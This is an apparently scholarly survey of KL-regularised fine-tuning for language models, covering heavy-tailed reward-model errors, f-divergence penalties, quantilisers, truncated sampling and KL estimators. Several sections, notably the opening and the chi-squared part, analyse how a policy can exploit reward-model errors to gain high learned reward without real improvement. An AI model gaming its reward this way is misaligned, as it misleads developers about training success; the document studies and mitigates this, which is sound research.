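The danger comes from errors in the reward model. Let the learned reward be U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. If V has a light tail but X makes the tail of U heavy, some policies have enormous learned reward and a KL close to zero. By Theorem 2, their true value exceeds the reference's by at most a vanishing amount. Developers might take a low KL and a high reward as signs of successful training, but both can occur without any improvement.

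Theorem 4 states that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, the expected true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as λ approaches zero. The factor exp(U/λ) in the formula for π* is exp(X/λ) times exp(V/λ), so the optimum shifts the distribution of V exactly as if there were no error. For example, if V is a standard normal variable under the reference policy, its mean under the optimal policy is 1/λ. However, the theorem needs slightly more than light tails. With exponential tails, as in the length example, there is no optimal policy once λ is small, so the limit makes sense only if the tails fall faster than every exponential, as normal tails do.

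### Tests on reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts that Llama 7B-chat had written. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens were roughly normal, as were Starling's on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify because of an outlier, but were consistent with a light tail.

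Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with an optimisation method designed to find adversarial prompts. The best sequence had a reward of only about 2.24, and Llama gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a KL of 13.35 nats, but would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same KL, a policy could choose only from the best 1 in 600,000 of Llama's responses. For this model, that would raise the average reward more than occasionally producing an extreme response.

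The tests are reassuring, but they covered two reward models that were small by current standards and searched only a tiny part of the possible sequences. A light-tailed reward makes a light-tailed error likely but does not guarantee it. The favourable theorem also requires errors to be independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues doubt holds in practice. They give an example in which the error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality, but occurs only for responses of middling quality. If an agent then chooses at random among responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold, the expected true value approaches the reference policy's as the threshold rises.

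Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that their low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies. No policy is optimal when the least upper bound is infinite, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow, and the true value might then grow too. They expect worse results if developers hold the KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, because a policy can then raise its learned reward by making rare errors more extreme without increasing the KL.

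A model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so its rewards are bounded and there is a unique optimum. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it follows a heavy-tailed distribution over the range it covers and reaches large enough values. With finitely many responses, a score that would have been infinite is instead very large, and the optimum may put most of its probability on the responses with the most extreme errors.

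A simple remedy for heavy-tailed rewards is to use a light-tailed or bounded reward instead. Pinsker's inequality then limits both gains and losses in reward, so a vanishing KL divergence allows only a vanishing gain. But bounding the reward can introduce an error. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and clipping would give a trading agent the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

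Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which weights large probability ratios more heavily, and proves that bounding this divergence also bounds the expected reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In the table above, the policy with a threshold of 1 million has a KL of 0.003 but an order-2 Rényi divergence of about 23.

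### A reference that is positive everywhere but too narrow

A normal distribution has positive density at every real number, and its KL from any other normal distribution is finite. With bounded rewards, the problem is then well defined, but the penalty can still be too steep to be useful. If the policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀,

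KL = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − 1/2.

As σ₀ approaches zero, the second term grows like 1/σ₀² and the KL tends to infinity. Suppose the policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean is 0.5 away from the reference's. The KL is 1.9 if the reference has a variance of 1, 12.5 if the variance is 0.01 and 128 if it is 0.001.

A narrow reference therefore almost fixes the optimal action. If the reward rises by g for each unit of the action, the optimum is a normal distribution with the same variance as the reference and a mean shifted by gσ₀²/λ. With g = 1, λ = 1 and a variance of 0.001, the mean shifts by 0.001. The penalty is logarithmic in the reference density, as in a finite problem, but the density at a fixed distance from the mean falls exponentially in 1/σ₀².

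Such references arise when a neural network learns from expert demonstrations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict a mean action and a variance by maximising the likelihood of an expert's actions. The predicted variance was small in states the expert had visited. It was even smaller in other states, where the network had no data and should have been least certain, so the penalty was most severe there.

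In their Proposition 1, the gradient of the policy's loss contains the term (a − μ₀)/σ₀², where a is the chosen action. For a fixed distance from the reference mean, this term grows without limit as the variance shrinks. To test this, they fixed a reference mean that achieved 60% of the best possible performance on simulated walking and running tasks, and changed only the variance, using values of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. With smaller variances, the KL and the gradients exploded and returns fell or stopped improving. Variances below 0.001 caused arithmetic overflow.

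Rudner and colleagues then used a Gaussian process as the reference, a statistical model whose variance is small near its data and larger far away. They compared their method with earlier ones on three locomotion tasks, with 15 demonstrations each, and two tasks for a simulated robot hand, with 25 each. Every experiment used six random seeds. Their method outperformed the others on all three locomotion tasks and did at least as well on both hand tasks. It learned to open a door with a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 interactions, while AWAC, the previous best method, needed four times as many.

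Those comparisons do not isolate the effect of the variance, since the Gaussian process could also have predicted better mean actions. A further experiment on the door task changed only the variance. Every reference had the same mean, which succeeded about 80% of the time when used alone. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles, the trained policies succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. With the Gaussian process variance, they succeeded close to 100% of the time. This is strong evidence that the variance was responsible on this task, because training with the neural network variances produced policies much worse than the shared mean alone.

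Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem. The maximum-likelihood and ensemble references in all the experiments already had a minimum of about 0.01. This keeps the KL from exploding, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards poor actions in unfamiliar states, where a useful reference would allow more variation. Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails than normal ones, caused the same problem less severely.

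The Gaussian process takes longer to evaluate, and the time grows with the number of demonstrations. On one running task, a training epoch that otherwise took 12 seconds took 16 with 1,000 data points and 47 with 15,000. But a single demonstration of 1,000 steps gave results as good as all 15 on that task.

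## Other divergences tested against the same conditions

If the reference policy has full support, the regularised problem has a best policy under each of the six penalties compared below, and that policy is unique for five of them. This is true even of forward KL, which can be infinite, and of chi-squared, which can reduce a response's probability to zero. Recent papers often state stricter conditions that guarantee an explicit formula for the best policy, but a best policy can exist without such a formula.

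### Six penalties from one definition

An f-divergence starts from a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Wu and colleagues define it as

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

An f-divergence applies a function f to the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, then averages the results over responses drawn from the reference. Setting f(x) = x ln x gives reverse KL, the usual penalty, and f(x) = −ln x gives forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π).

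Most of the conditions reduce to properties of f. The proof that KL is nonnegative used only Jensen's inequality and f(1) = 0, so it covers every f-divergence. If the reference has full support and its smallest probability is p_min, the ratio of policy probability to reference probability is at most 1/p_min. D_f is then finite and continuous on all of Π whenever f(0) is finite. If f is strictly convex, so is D_f.

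| Divergence | f(x) | Finite and continuous on Π | Nonnegative | Strictly convex | Best policy has full support | Explicit solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | x ln x | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forward KL | −ln x | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to one constant |
| Jensen–Shannon | x ln x − (x + 1) ln[(x + 1)/2] | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to one constant |
| Chi-squared | (x − 1)² | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always | Up to one constant |
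| Chi-squared plus KL | x ln x + (x − 1)² | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to one constant |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of x − 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Not always | No |

"Up to one constant" means the formula contains a number τ, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This constant factors out as 1/Z only for reverse KL. For the other divergences, a computer can find τ by bisection, as *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) points out.

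The next table gives the best policies for the three-response example, where the reference is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| Divergence | Best policy at λ = 1 | Best policy at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) | (0.00, 0.00, 1.00) |
| Forward KL | (0.27, 0.25, 0.48) | (0.03, 0.03, 0.94) |
| Jensen–Shannon | (0.08, 0.14, 0.77) | (0.00, 0.00, 1.00) |
| Chi-squared | (0.45, 0.375, 0.175) | (0, 0.375, 0.625) |
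| Chi-squared plus KL | (0.50, 0.35, 0.15) | (0.00, 0.43, 0.57) |
| Total variation | many | (0, 0, 1) |

The strength of regularisation at a given λ varies between rows. Close to the reference, a smooth f-divergence is approximately ½f″(1) times the chi-squared divergence, and f″(1) is 1 for both directions of KL, 1/2 for Jensen–Shannon, 2 for chi-squared and 3 for chi-squared plus KL. Jensen–Shannon is also bounded. The form given here, which is twice the usual definition, never exceeds 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, however far the policy moves from the reference.

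### Forward KL can be infinite

If a policy drops a response that the reference uses, forward KL is infinite, so it fails the continuity condition. It is still lower semicontinuous, because it climbs to infinity as the probability falls to zero and never jumps up at the limit. It is also zero at the reference. A best policy therefore exists, and strict convexity makes it unique. Its formula is

π(y) = λπ_ref(y)/(τ − r(y)),

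where τ is above the highest reward. In the example at λ = 1, τ is 2.21.

The infinite penalty under forward KL keeps the probability of every response above zero, and its effect is much stronger than that of reverse KL. At λ = 0.1, the best policy answers A 3% of the time under forward KL, but only about once in 80 million times under reverse KL. As λ shrinks, the probability of A falls in proportion to λ under forward KL and exponentially in 1/λ under reverse KL.

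Zeros in the reference have the opposite effect. If π_ref(y) = 0, forward KL has no term for that response, so the policy can give it positive probability without an infinite penalty. With the reference (2/3, 1/3, 0) and λ = 1, C must have probability zero under reverse KL, but the best policy under forward KL gives each response a probability of one third. If C's reward rises to 20, its probability rises to 95%. But the best policy under forward KL may not be unique. If the reference gives zero probability to two responses that share the highest reward, the objective does not determine how to divide probability between them.

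Forward KL combines several references through their weighted average, g. The penalty Σ αᵢKL(πᵢ‖π) depends on π only through the sum of −g(y) ln π(y), so it equals the forward KL from g plus a constant. For the references (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with equal weights, g is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the best policy gives the third answer, C, 48% of the time. Reverse KL would rule C out because the first reference gives it zero probability.

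### Chi-squared can remove a response

For the chi-squared penalty, Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, give the best policy as

π(y) = π_ref(y) [1 + (r(y) − τ)/(2λ)]₊,

where the subscript + replaces a negative number by zero. At λ = 1, τ is 0.5, the return of the reference. The factors in brackets are 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, which give (0.45, 0.375, 0.175). At λ = 0.1, the same τ would give A a factor of −1.5, so the formula sets A to zero. The remaining probabilities then add up to 1 when τ is 0.95, and the best policy is (0, 0.375, 0.625).

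With the chi-squared penalty, the best policy gives A zero probability once λ falls to 0.25, and B zero probability once it falls to 0.05. For any smaller λ it always answers C, so the regulariser does not reduce the return. KL never gives exactly this policy at a positive λ. The difference comes from the slope of f at zero, which is finite for chi-squared and infinite for KL. Raising A's probability slightly above zero therefore lowers the chi-squared penalty by at most 2λ per unit of probability, which a low enough reward for A can outweigh.

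Adding KL to chi-squared restores the infinite slope. At λ = 0.1 the best policy then answers A about once in 1,500 attempts.

A one-parameter family shows where KL stands. Latham and Moharrami consider the functions

f_α(x) = (x^α − αx + α − 1)/(α(α − 1)),

for α > 0 other than 1. With α = 2 this is half of chi-squared, and as α approaches 1 it approaches KL. The slope is (x^(α−1) − 1)/(α − 1). For α > 1 the slope at zero is finite, so the best policy can drop responses that the reference uses. For α < 1 the slope stays below 1/(1 − α) however large x becomes, so the penalty for using a response that the reference excludes is finite. Only at α = 1 is the slope infinite at both ends. KL is therefore the one member of this family whose best policy always uses exactly the responses that the reference uses.

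### Total variation does not settle ties

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that must move to turn one policy into the other. At λ = 1, moving a unit of probability from A to C adds 2 to the reward and 1 to the penalty, so the best policies give A zero probability. Moving a unit from B to C adds 1 to both, which leaves the score unchanged. Every policy (0, t, 1 − t) with t between 0 and 0.3 is therefore optimal, with a score of 1.1.

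The best policy jumps as λ changes. It is the reference for λ above 2, (0, 0.3, 0.7) for λ between 1 and 2, and "always C" for λ below 1. With these rewards, policies tie only at the two jumps. If B and C both have a reward of 2, however, policies tie for every λ below 2, because any division between them of the probability taken from A gives the same result. Total variation is continuous and nonnegative, so a best policy always exists, but it is little better than no penalty at choosing among tied responses.

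### What the condition on f′ is for

Proposition 2.3 of Wu and colleagues assumes that π_ref(y) > 0 for every response, and that the derivative f′ is invertible and undefined at zero. The best policy is then

π(y) = π_ref(y) (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − τ)/λ).

The proof uses Lagrange multipliers: τ for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, and a multiplier α(y) ≥ 0 for each requirement that π(y) ≥ 0. At the optimum,

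r(y) − λf′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − τ + α(y) = 0,

and α(y) can be positive only where π(y) = 0. If f′ is undefined at zero, no response can have zero probability, so every α(y) is zero and inverting f′ gives the formula. Both directions of KL, Jensen–Shannon and chi-squared plus KL meet the condition. Chi-squared fails it because f′(0) = −2. Total variation fails it too, since its slope takes only the values −1/2 and 1/2 and so has no inverse.

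Chi-squared regularisation nevertheless has a unique best policy, so the condition on f′ is not needed for existence or uniqueness. Proposition 2 of Latham and Moharrami requires f to be lower semicontinuous, strictly convex, and differentiable at positive ratios, and the reference policy to have full support, but it allows f′ to have any limit at zero. If the limit is finite, the formula for the best policy gives a response zero probability whenever (r(y) − τ)/λ is at or below that limit. If the limit is minus infinity, the formula is the same as in Proposition 2.3.

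Their proof uses compactness and semicontinuity to show that a best policy exists, and strict convexity to show that it is unique, as in the earlier sections. They use the derivative only afterwards, to work out what that policy is. The limit of f′ at zero is also a clearer test than whether f′ is defined there, because that depends on the domain an author chooses for f′.

Labbi and colleagues also need the infinite slope, because they use the formula to turn unrestricted numbers into policies, as softmax does, and a finite slope at zero would make this map non-smooth. For discounted problems with many steps, they prove that the number of samples needed for learning grows polynomially with problem size for some members of the α family with α below 1, whereas their bound for softmax with an entropy penalty grows exponentially.

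With infinitely many responses, a suitable τ may not exist, so Tang (2024) assumes that one does in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*. Suppose the reference chooses an action a uniformly between 0 and 1, the reward is −4√a, and the penalty is forward KL with λ = 1. The formula gives a density of 1/(τ + 4√a), which is positive everywhere only if τ is at least zero. Its integral is largest at τ = 0, where it is only 1/2. The best distribution puts the other half of the probability on exactly a = 0, where forward KL imposes no penalty because the reference has no probability there. There is therefore no best policy among those with a density. Reverse KL avoids this problem because this reward is bounded above.

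### DPO with other divergences

The formula can also be inverted, as DPO inverts the KL solution. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, use the condition on f′ to show that

r(y) = λf′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant,

where the constant cancels when two rewards are compared, as λ ln Z does in DPO. Their method, f-DPO, minimises

−ln σ(λf′(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − λf′(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))),

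where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Choosing reverse KL gives ordinary DPO.

Here the zero probabilities produced by chi-squared do cause harm. In the example at λ = 0.1, the values of λf′ for A, B and C are −0.2, 0.05 and 1.05. The difference between C and B is 1, which is correct, but the difference between B and A is 0.25 instead of 1, because A has zero probability and lowering the reward of such a response further doesn't change the policy. The policy therefore implies that people prefer B to A 56% of the time, when the rewards imply 73%.

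Wang and colleagues also write the optimal policy as π_ref (f′)⁻¹(r/λ)/Z, with the constant as a divisor. Tang objects that this is wrong except for KL, and it does fail in the example. For chi-squared at λ = 1, the formula gives (0.48, 0.36, 0.16), which scores 0.608, while the true optimum scores 0.6125. The f-DPO loss does not depend on this formula. Tang's own substitute is easier to sample from, but it also normalises after solving the unconstrained problem. For forward KL, it makes each probability proportional to π_ref/r, so samples with higher rewards become less likely.

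To compare divergences, Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness and generated 25 responses to each test prompt. Reverse KL gave the highest accuracy, 67.2%, and the least varied responses, with an entropy of 12.25. Jensen–Shannon was close, at 66.8% and 12.31. Forward KL gave the most varied responses, with an entropy of 13.01, but its accuracy was only 54.3%. Three divergences intermediate between forward and reverse KL had accuracies from 57% to 62%. The experiment used one training configuration, so some of these differences may reflect the strength of each penalty more than its shape.

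Wang and colleagues also tried the penalties with PPO on film reviews. Subtracting forward KL or Jensen–Shannon from the reward made training unstable because these penalties varied over a much wider range than reverse KL and made the value function hard to learn. Moving the penalty from the reward into a separate loss helped, but f-DPO still achieved more reward for a given divergence.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, criticise f-DPO for not preserving DPO's optimal policy. This is unavoidable because changing the penalty changes the problem being solved. Their alternative keeps the KL-regularised optimum and changes only the loss. In dialogue experiments with the same size of Pythia model, versions of it improved both win rate and diversity over DPO, while f-DPO traded one for the other. A developer who wants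 more varied responses may therefore not need to replace KL.

### A hard cap on the probability ratio

A quantiliser is an agent that chooses at random from the best fraction q of what a trusted distribution would do. In the closed-form definition from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), options above the quality threshold receive their original probability divided by q, options below it receive none, and options exactly at the threshold share the remaining probability in proportion to their original probabilities.

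When q = 0.5 in the example, the best half of the reference's probability consists of all of C, all of B and 0.1 from A. Dividing by 0.5 gives the policy (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), with a return of 1. With q = 0.25 the policy is (0, 0.6, 0.4), and with q = 0.1 it always answers C.

The quantiliser makes no response more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy, and it has the highest return of any policy that respects this cap. It therefore solves a regularised problem in which f(x) is 0 for x up to 1/q and infinite above. Like the closed constraints discussed earlier, this penalty is lower semicontinuous, and it is zero at the reference, so a best policy exists. The strength λ has no effect, because multiplying zero or infinity by a positive number leaves it unchanged, and q sets the strength of the regularisation instead.

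The penalty is not strictly convex, so more than one policy can be optimal. With rewards 0, 2 and 2 and q = 0.2, the cap limits the probability of C to 0.5, and every policy that never answers A and respects this limit is optimal. The rule for options at the threshold selects (0, 0.75, 0.25), which keeps the reference policy's odds between B and C.

The cap gives a safety guarantee that KL lacks. If the expected amount of some harm is c under the reference, it is at most c/q under the quantiliser, even if nobody knows which responses cause the harm. With q = 0.01, the total probability of a set of responses can rise from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. The quantiliser's KL from the reference is then at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but a KL limit of 4.6 nats would by itself guarantee only that the set's probability stays below 38%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking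 an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from, the same difficulty discussed earlier for predictive models of human behaviour.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is sceptical of methods that make an agent optimise less strongly. It expects them to reduce performance significantly, because they restrict planning and execution uniformly, and does not consider the benefit worth the loss. The quantiliser in the example loses performance because its formula uses only the ranking of the rewards. At q = 0.5, it answers C only 20% of the time, even if C's reward is a thousand.

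### Chi-squared penalties and over-optimisation

A chi-squared penalty restricts responses that are rare under the reference policy more than KL does, but less than a hard cap. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability p has a chi-squared divergence of 1/p − 1 from the reference. For a one-in-a-million response, this is 999,999, compared with a KL of 13.8. In the earlier example, C is such a response and has a reward of 20. At λ = 1, the KL-regularised optimum almost always answers C, while the chi-squared optimum does so about 0.001% of the time.

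This matters for over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits the reward model's errors. Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference's responses is ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the policy's responses is at most

ε√(1 + χ²),

where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. A limit on χ² therefore limits how far the policy can exploit the errors, even when they are heavy-tailed. KL gives no such guarantee. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the policy that raised the expected reward a hundredfold at a KL of 0.003 has a chi-squared divergence of about 10 billion. With those rewards the KL-regularised problem has no finite value, but under a chi-squared penalty no policy can score above 1.5 + 0.19/λ.

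*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) applies this idea in chi-squared preference optimisation, a version of DPO whose penalty combines chi-squared with KL. Chi-squared restrains large ratios, and KL keeps the probability of every response above zero, so that the policy still determines the rewards. The paper's statistical guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy that the trained policy is compared with, not every policy that training might reach. The paper also proves that no such guarantee is possible for general preferences, which need not come from any reward function. Its experiments compare the method with DPO on only one task, summarising forum posts, which is limited evidence for language models in general, so the mathematical argument is stronger than the experimental evidence.

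In simulations with 10 actions, Wu and colleagues found smaller gaps from the optimum with chi-squared plus KL than with KL alone. They measured how quickly an algorithm learns the best regularised policy, so their results are not evidence about whether that policy exploits errors.

The protection also holds back rare but excellent responses, because the penalty applies to them just as it does to errors. At λ = 1, the one-in-a-million response would need a reward of about a million for the optimum to give it half the time, whereas about 15 is enough under KL.

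Long responses make the chi-squared penalty harder to set. KL never exceeds ln(1 + χ²), so a policy with a KL of 8 nats has a chi-squared divergence of at least about 2,980. As Tang notes, f-divergences in general lack the chain rule that lets KL split into a sum over steps. If the chi-squared divergence from the reference is 0.1 at every token, regardless of the preceding tokens, then each token multiplies 1 + χ² by 1.1. The chi-squared divergence of the whole response is then about 9 for 24 tokens and about 10⁴¹ for 1,000. A developer would have to reduce λ steeply as responses get longer, or apply the penalty to each token separately, which changes the objective.

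## The conditions in language-model training

In theory, a language model trained with a KL penalty satisfies every condition so far. It has finitely many possible responses and its reference policy has full support, so there is exactly one best policy. In practice, training programs often sample from truncated distributions, estimate the KL from single responses or set λ to zero. They also search only among the policies that a network can represent. Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from training with verifiable rewards, usually a 0 or 1 from an automatic verifier.

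### Truncated sampling brings zeros back

A softmax gives every token with a finite logit a positive probability, but later steps can set some probabilities to zero. A mask sets a token's logit to minus infinity, for example to keep the output in a required format. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Rounding can also produce zeros. In 32-bit arithmetic, a token whose logit is more than about 104 below the highest gets probability zero, unless the program works with logarithms throughout.

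Suppose the policy and the reference are both (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Top-p sampling with p = 0.8 truncates this distribution to (2/3, 1/3, 0). The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.11 nats if a program truncates only the policy, but infinite if it truncates only the reference.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a related mismatch. PPO and GRPO generate a batch of responses with an old policy, π_old, and then make several updates on that batch. To correct for the difference between π_old and the current policy, π, they weight each token by the importance ratio π/π_old, which should average 1 over tokens drawn from π_old. Suppose truncation changes the sampler's probabilities from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (2/3, 1/3, 0), but the training program calculates π without truncation. Before any update, the ratio is then 0.9 for both tokens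 that can be sampled, so its average is also 0.9. The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, so even if each were 0.99, the ratio for a response of 1,000 tokens would be about 0.00004.

DeepSeek found that this mismatch destabilises training. It still truncates to keep extremely unlikely tokens out of the training data. Its fix, Keep Sampling Mask, records which tokens the sampler excluded and excludes them from the current policy too, which restores the ratios in the example to 1. DeepSeek says that combining truncation with this mask keeps the model's language consistent during training, but gives no numbers.

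Keeping the mask fixed throughout an update also makes the return of a truncated policy continuous during that update. If the mask is recomputed, the return can jump as the logits change. For example, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 excludes token C when A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but moving a little probability from B to C brings C back at about 10%.

Zero probabilities in the reference policy cause a more basic problem for sampling. *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (2025) studies language models that fill in hidden tokens in an order chosen by a policy. If the reference always fills in the position where the model is most confident, the policy will sample orders that have zero probability under the reference, so the KL divergence cannot be estimated from samples. One remedy is to use a softmax over confidence as the reference,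 which gives every position some probability. The other is to restrict both the policy and the reference to the same k positions.

### Questions kept, gained and lost

Full support makes little practical difference if a correct response is too rare to sample. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a question as accessible to a model if at least one of a fixed number of sampled responses passed the verifier. They compared the model before and after training and classified each question as kept, gained, lost or accessible at neither point.

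The number of attempts limits how small a success probability can be detected. If a model answers correctly with probability s, at least one of n attempts is correct with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. If 8,192 attempts all fail, s could still be as high as 0.00037 at the 95% confidence level. Wu and colleagues used 4,096 or 8,192 attempts for most mathematics comparisons, and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other tasks.

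| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses exceeded gains for every model tested, even though training made correct answers more reliable. On a leg-counting task, an earlier version of ProRL succeeded on 28% of questions at the first attempt, compared with 4% for its base model. With 1,024 attempts, it reached 30%, while the base model reached 40%.

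Luck in sampling moves some questions between groups, but if the two models were equally able, it would produce about as many gains as losses. ProRL's 175 losses and 48 gains are far from an even split, while Phi4's 23 losses and 16 gains could be due to luck. Some losses may be questions that the model answered correctly before training only by guessing. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would almost certainly succeed at least once in 8,192 attempts. Training makes a model's answers less varied, which makes such successes less likely.

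The KL penalty does not explain the losses. If the base model answers a question correctly with probability c, the KL-regularised optimum does so with probability

c e^(1/λ)/(1 − c + c e^(1/λ)),

which is never below c. Wu and colleagues prove that this optimum makes every correct response at least as likely as before, so its expected success rate cannot fall for any number of attempts. At λ = 0.1, a success rate of one in a thousand would rise to 96%, and one in a million to 2%. A model that loses questions has therefore not reached the optimum.

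Losses also occur without the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues compared training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate worked solutions with training it on the same dataset using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL term. Imitation gained at least as many questions as it lost on all six benchmarks, while DAPO lost more than it gained on four. On the Minerva benchmark, DAPO scored 41% at the first attempt and imitation scored 36%. After 256 attempts, imitation reached 67%, the base model 63% and DAPO 55%.

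A more likely cause is that training samples only a few responses to each question. With 16 samples, a correct response of probability one in a million has about a 16-in-a-million chance of appearing, and training cannot reinforce it directly until it does. The responses that do appear gain probability, which reduces the probability of others.

Training sometimes lets a model solve questions that the base model did not, and Wu and colleagues offer two hypotheses about when this happens. One is that the base model can already perform each part of a task but rarely gets every part right at once. If each step of a 20-step solution succeeds 70% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 95% raises the overall rate to 36%. The other hypothesis is that training teaches the model to write answers in a form the verifier accepts. In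 both cases training makes existing abilities more reliable, which fits the results on colouring graphs with 20 vertices. ProRL solved 88% of these problems on the first attempt and the base model solved none, but the base model solved 90% within 4,096 attempts.

### Changing the anchor

If rare correct responses are the problem, a developer could make them more likely under the reference. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, multiply the reference probability of each response by a positive guide function q(y). The optimum is then proportional to

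q(y) π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ).

In the three-response example, setting q to 5 for C and to 1 for A and B raises the optimal probability of C from 34% to 72%. If the reference gives C zero probability, no finite q can raise its optimal probability, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

They motivate the method with a theorem, credited to Wu and colleagues, that training with a reverse KL penalty cannot make a correct response practically accessible unless it already was under the reference policy. This does not hold for the exact optimum, which can raise a response's probability from one in a million to 2%. Any such limit must therefore come from sampling and training rather than from the penalty itself.

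Replacing π_ref with qπ_ref is equivalent to keeping the ordinary KL penalty and adding λ ln q(y) to the reward. The best-performing version sets q above 1 at tokens where the model is very uncertain, so it is a selective entropy bonus. Like other entropy bonuses, it can lower the return and favour longer responses.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three sets of competition mathematics problems. The table gives average success rates.

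| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without KL | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with forward KL | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| SAGE, random q | 26.7% | 72.2% |
| SAGE, q based on uncertainty | 28.4% | 72.9% |

The evidence for the guide function is weak. On individual benchmarks, the differences between SAGE and ordinary GRPO are mostly smaller than the variation across the five random seeds, and a random q achieved about half the improvement at 256 attempts. On a second model, which already produced long chains of reasoning, SAGE scored 77.4% with 64 attempts, slightly above GRPO's 77.1% but below the starting model's 77.8%.

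### Estimating the penalty from samples

KL is never negative, but the log-ratio of a single response can be. Let u = π_ref(y)/π(y). The simplest estimator of the KL, called k1, is −ln u. An alternative called k3 is

u − 1 − ln u,

which is never negative because ln u never exceeds u − 1. If π has full support, the average of u under π is Σ π_ref(y) = 1, so the extra terms cancel on average and k3 has the same mean as k1. A third estimator, k2, is half the square of ln u. For the policy that gives A, B and C one third each:

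| Estimator | Sample A | Sample B | Sample C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.59 | 0.11 | 1.20 | 0.24 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| k3 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The true KL is 0.24. Both k1 and k3 are correct on average, but the standard deviation of k3 is 0.20, against 0.74 for k1. With truncation, k3 is no longer correct on average. For the policy (2/3, 1/3, 0), u is 0.9 for both possible responses, so k3 always gives 0.005, while the true KL is 0.105.

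An estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that the gradient of an average over sampled responses has two parts, because changing the policy changes both the estimate for each response and how often each response occurs. A program calculates only the first part if it adds the estimator to the loss, and only the second if it subtracts the estimator from the reward.

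For k1, the first part of the gradient is zero on average, so putting k1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty. The second part is the whole gradient, so putting k1 in the reward is correct.

GRPO usually puts k3 in the loss, where its average gradient is that of forward KL. With one prompt and exact gradients, a program that appears to penalise reverse KL would therefore converge to the forward-KL optimum. In the three-response example at λ = 1, this is (0.27, 0.25, 0.48) instead of the reverse-KL optimum, (0.28, 0.38, 0.34).

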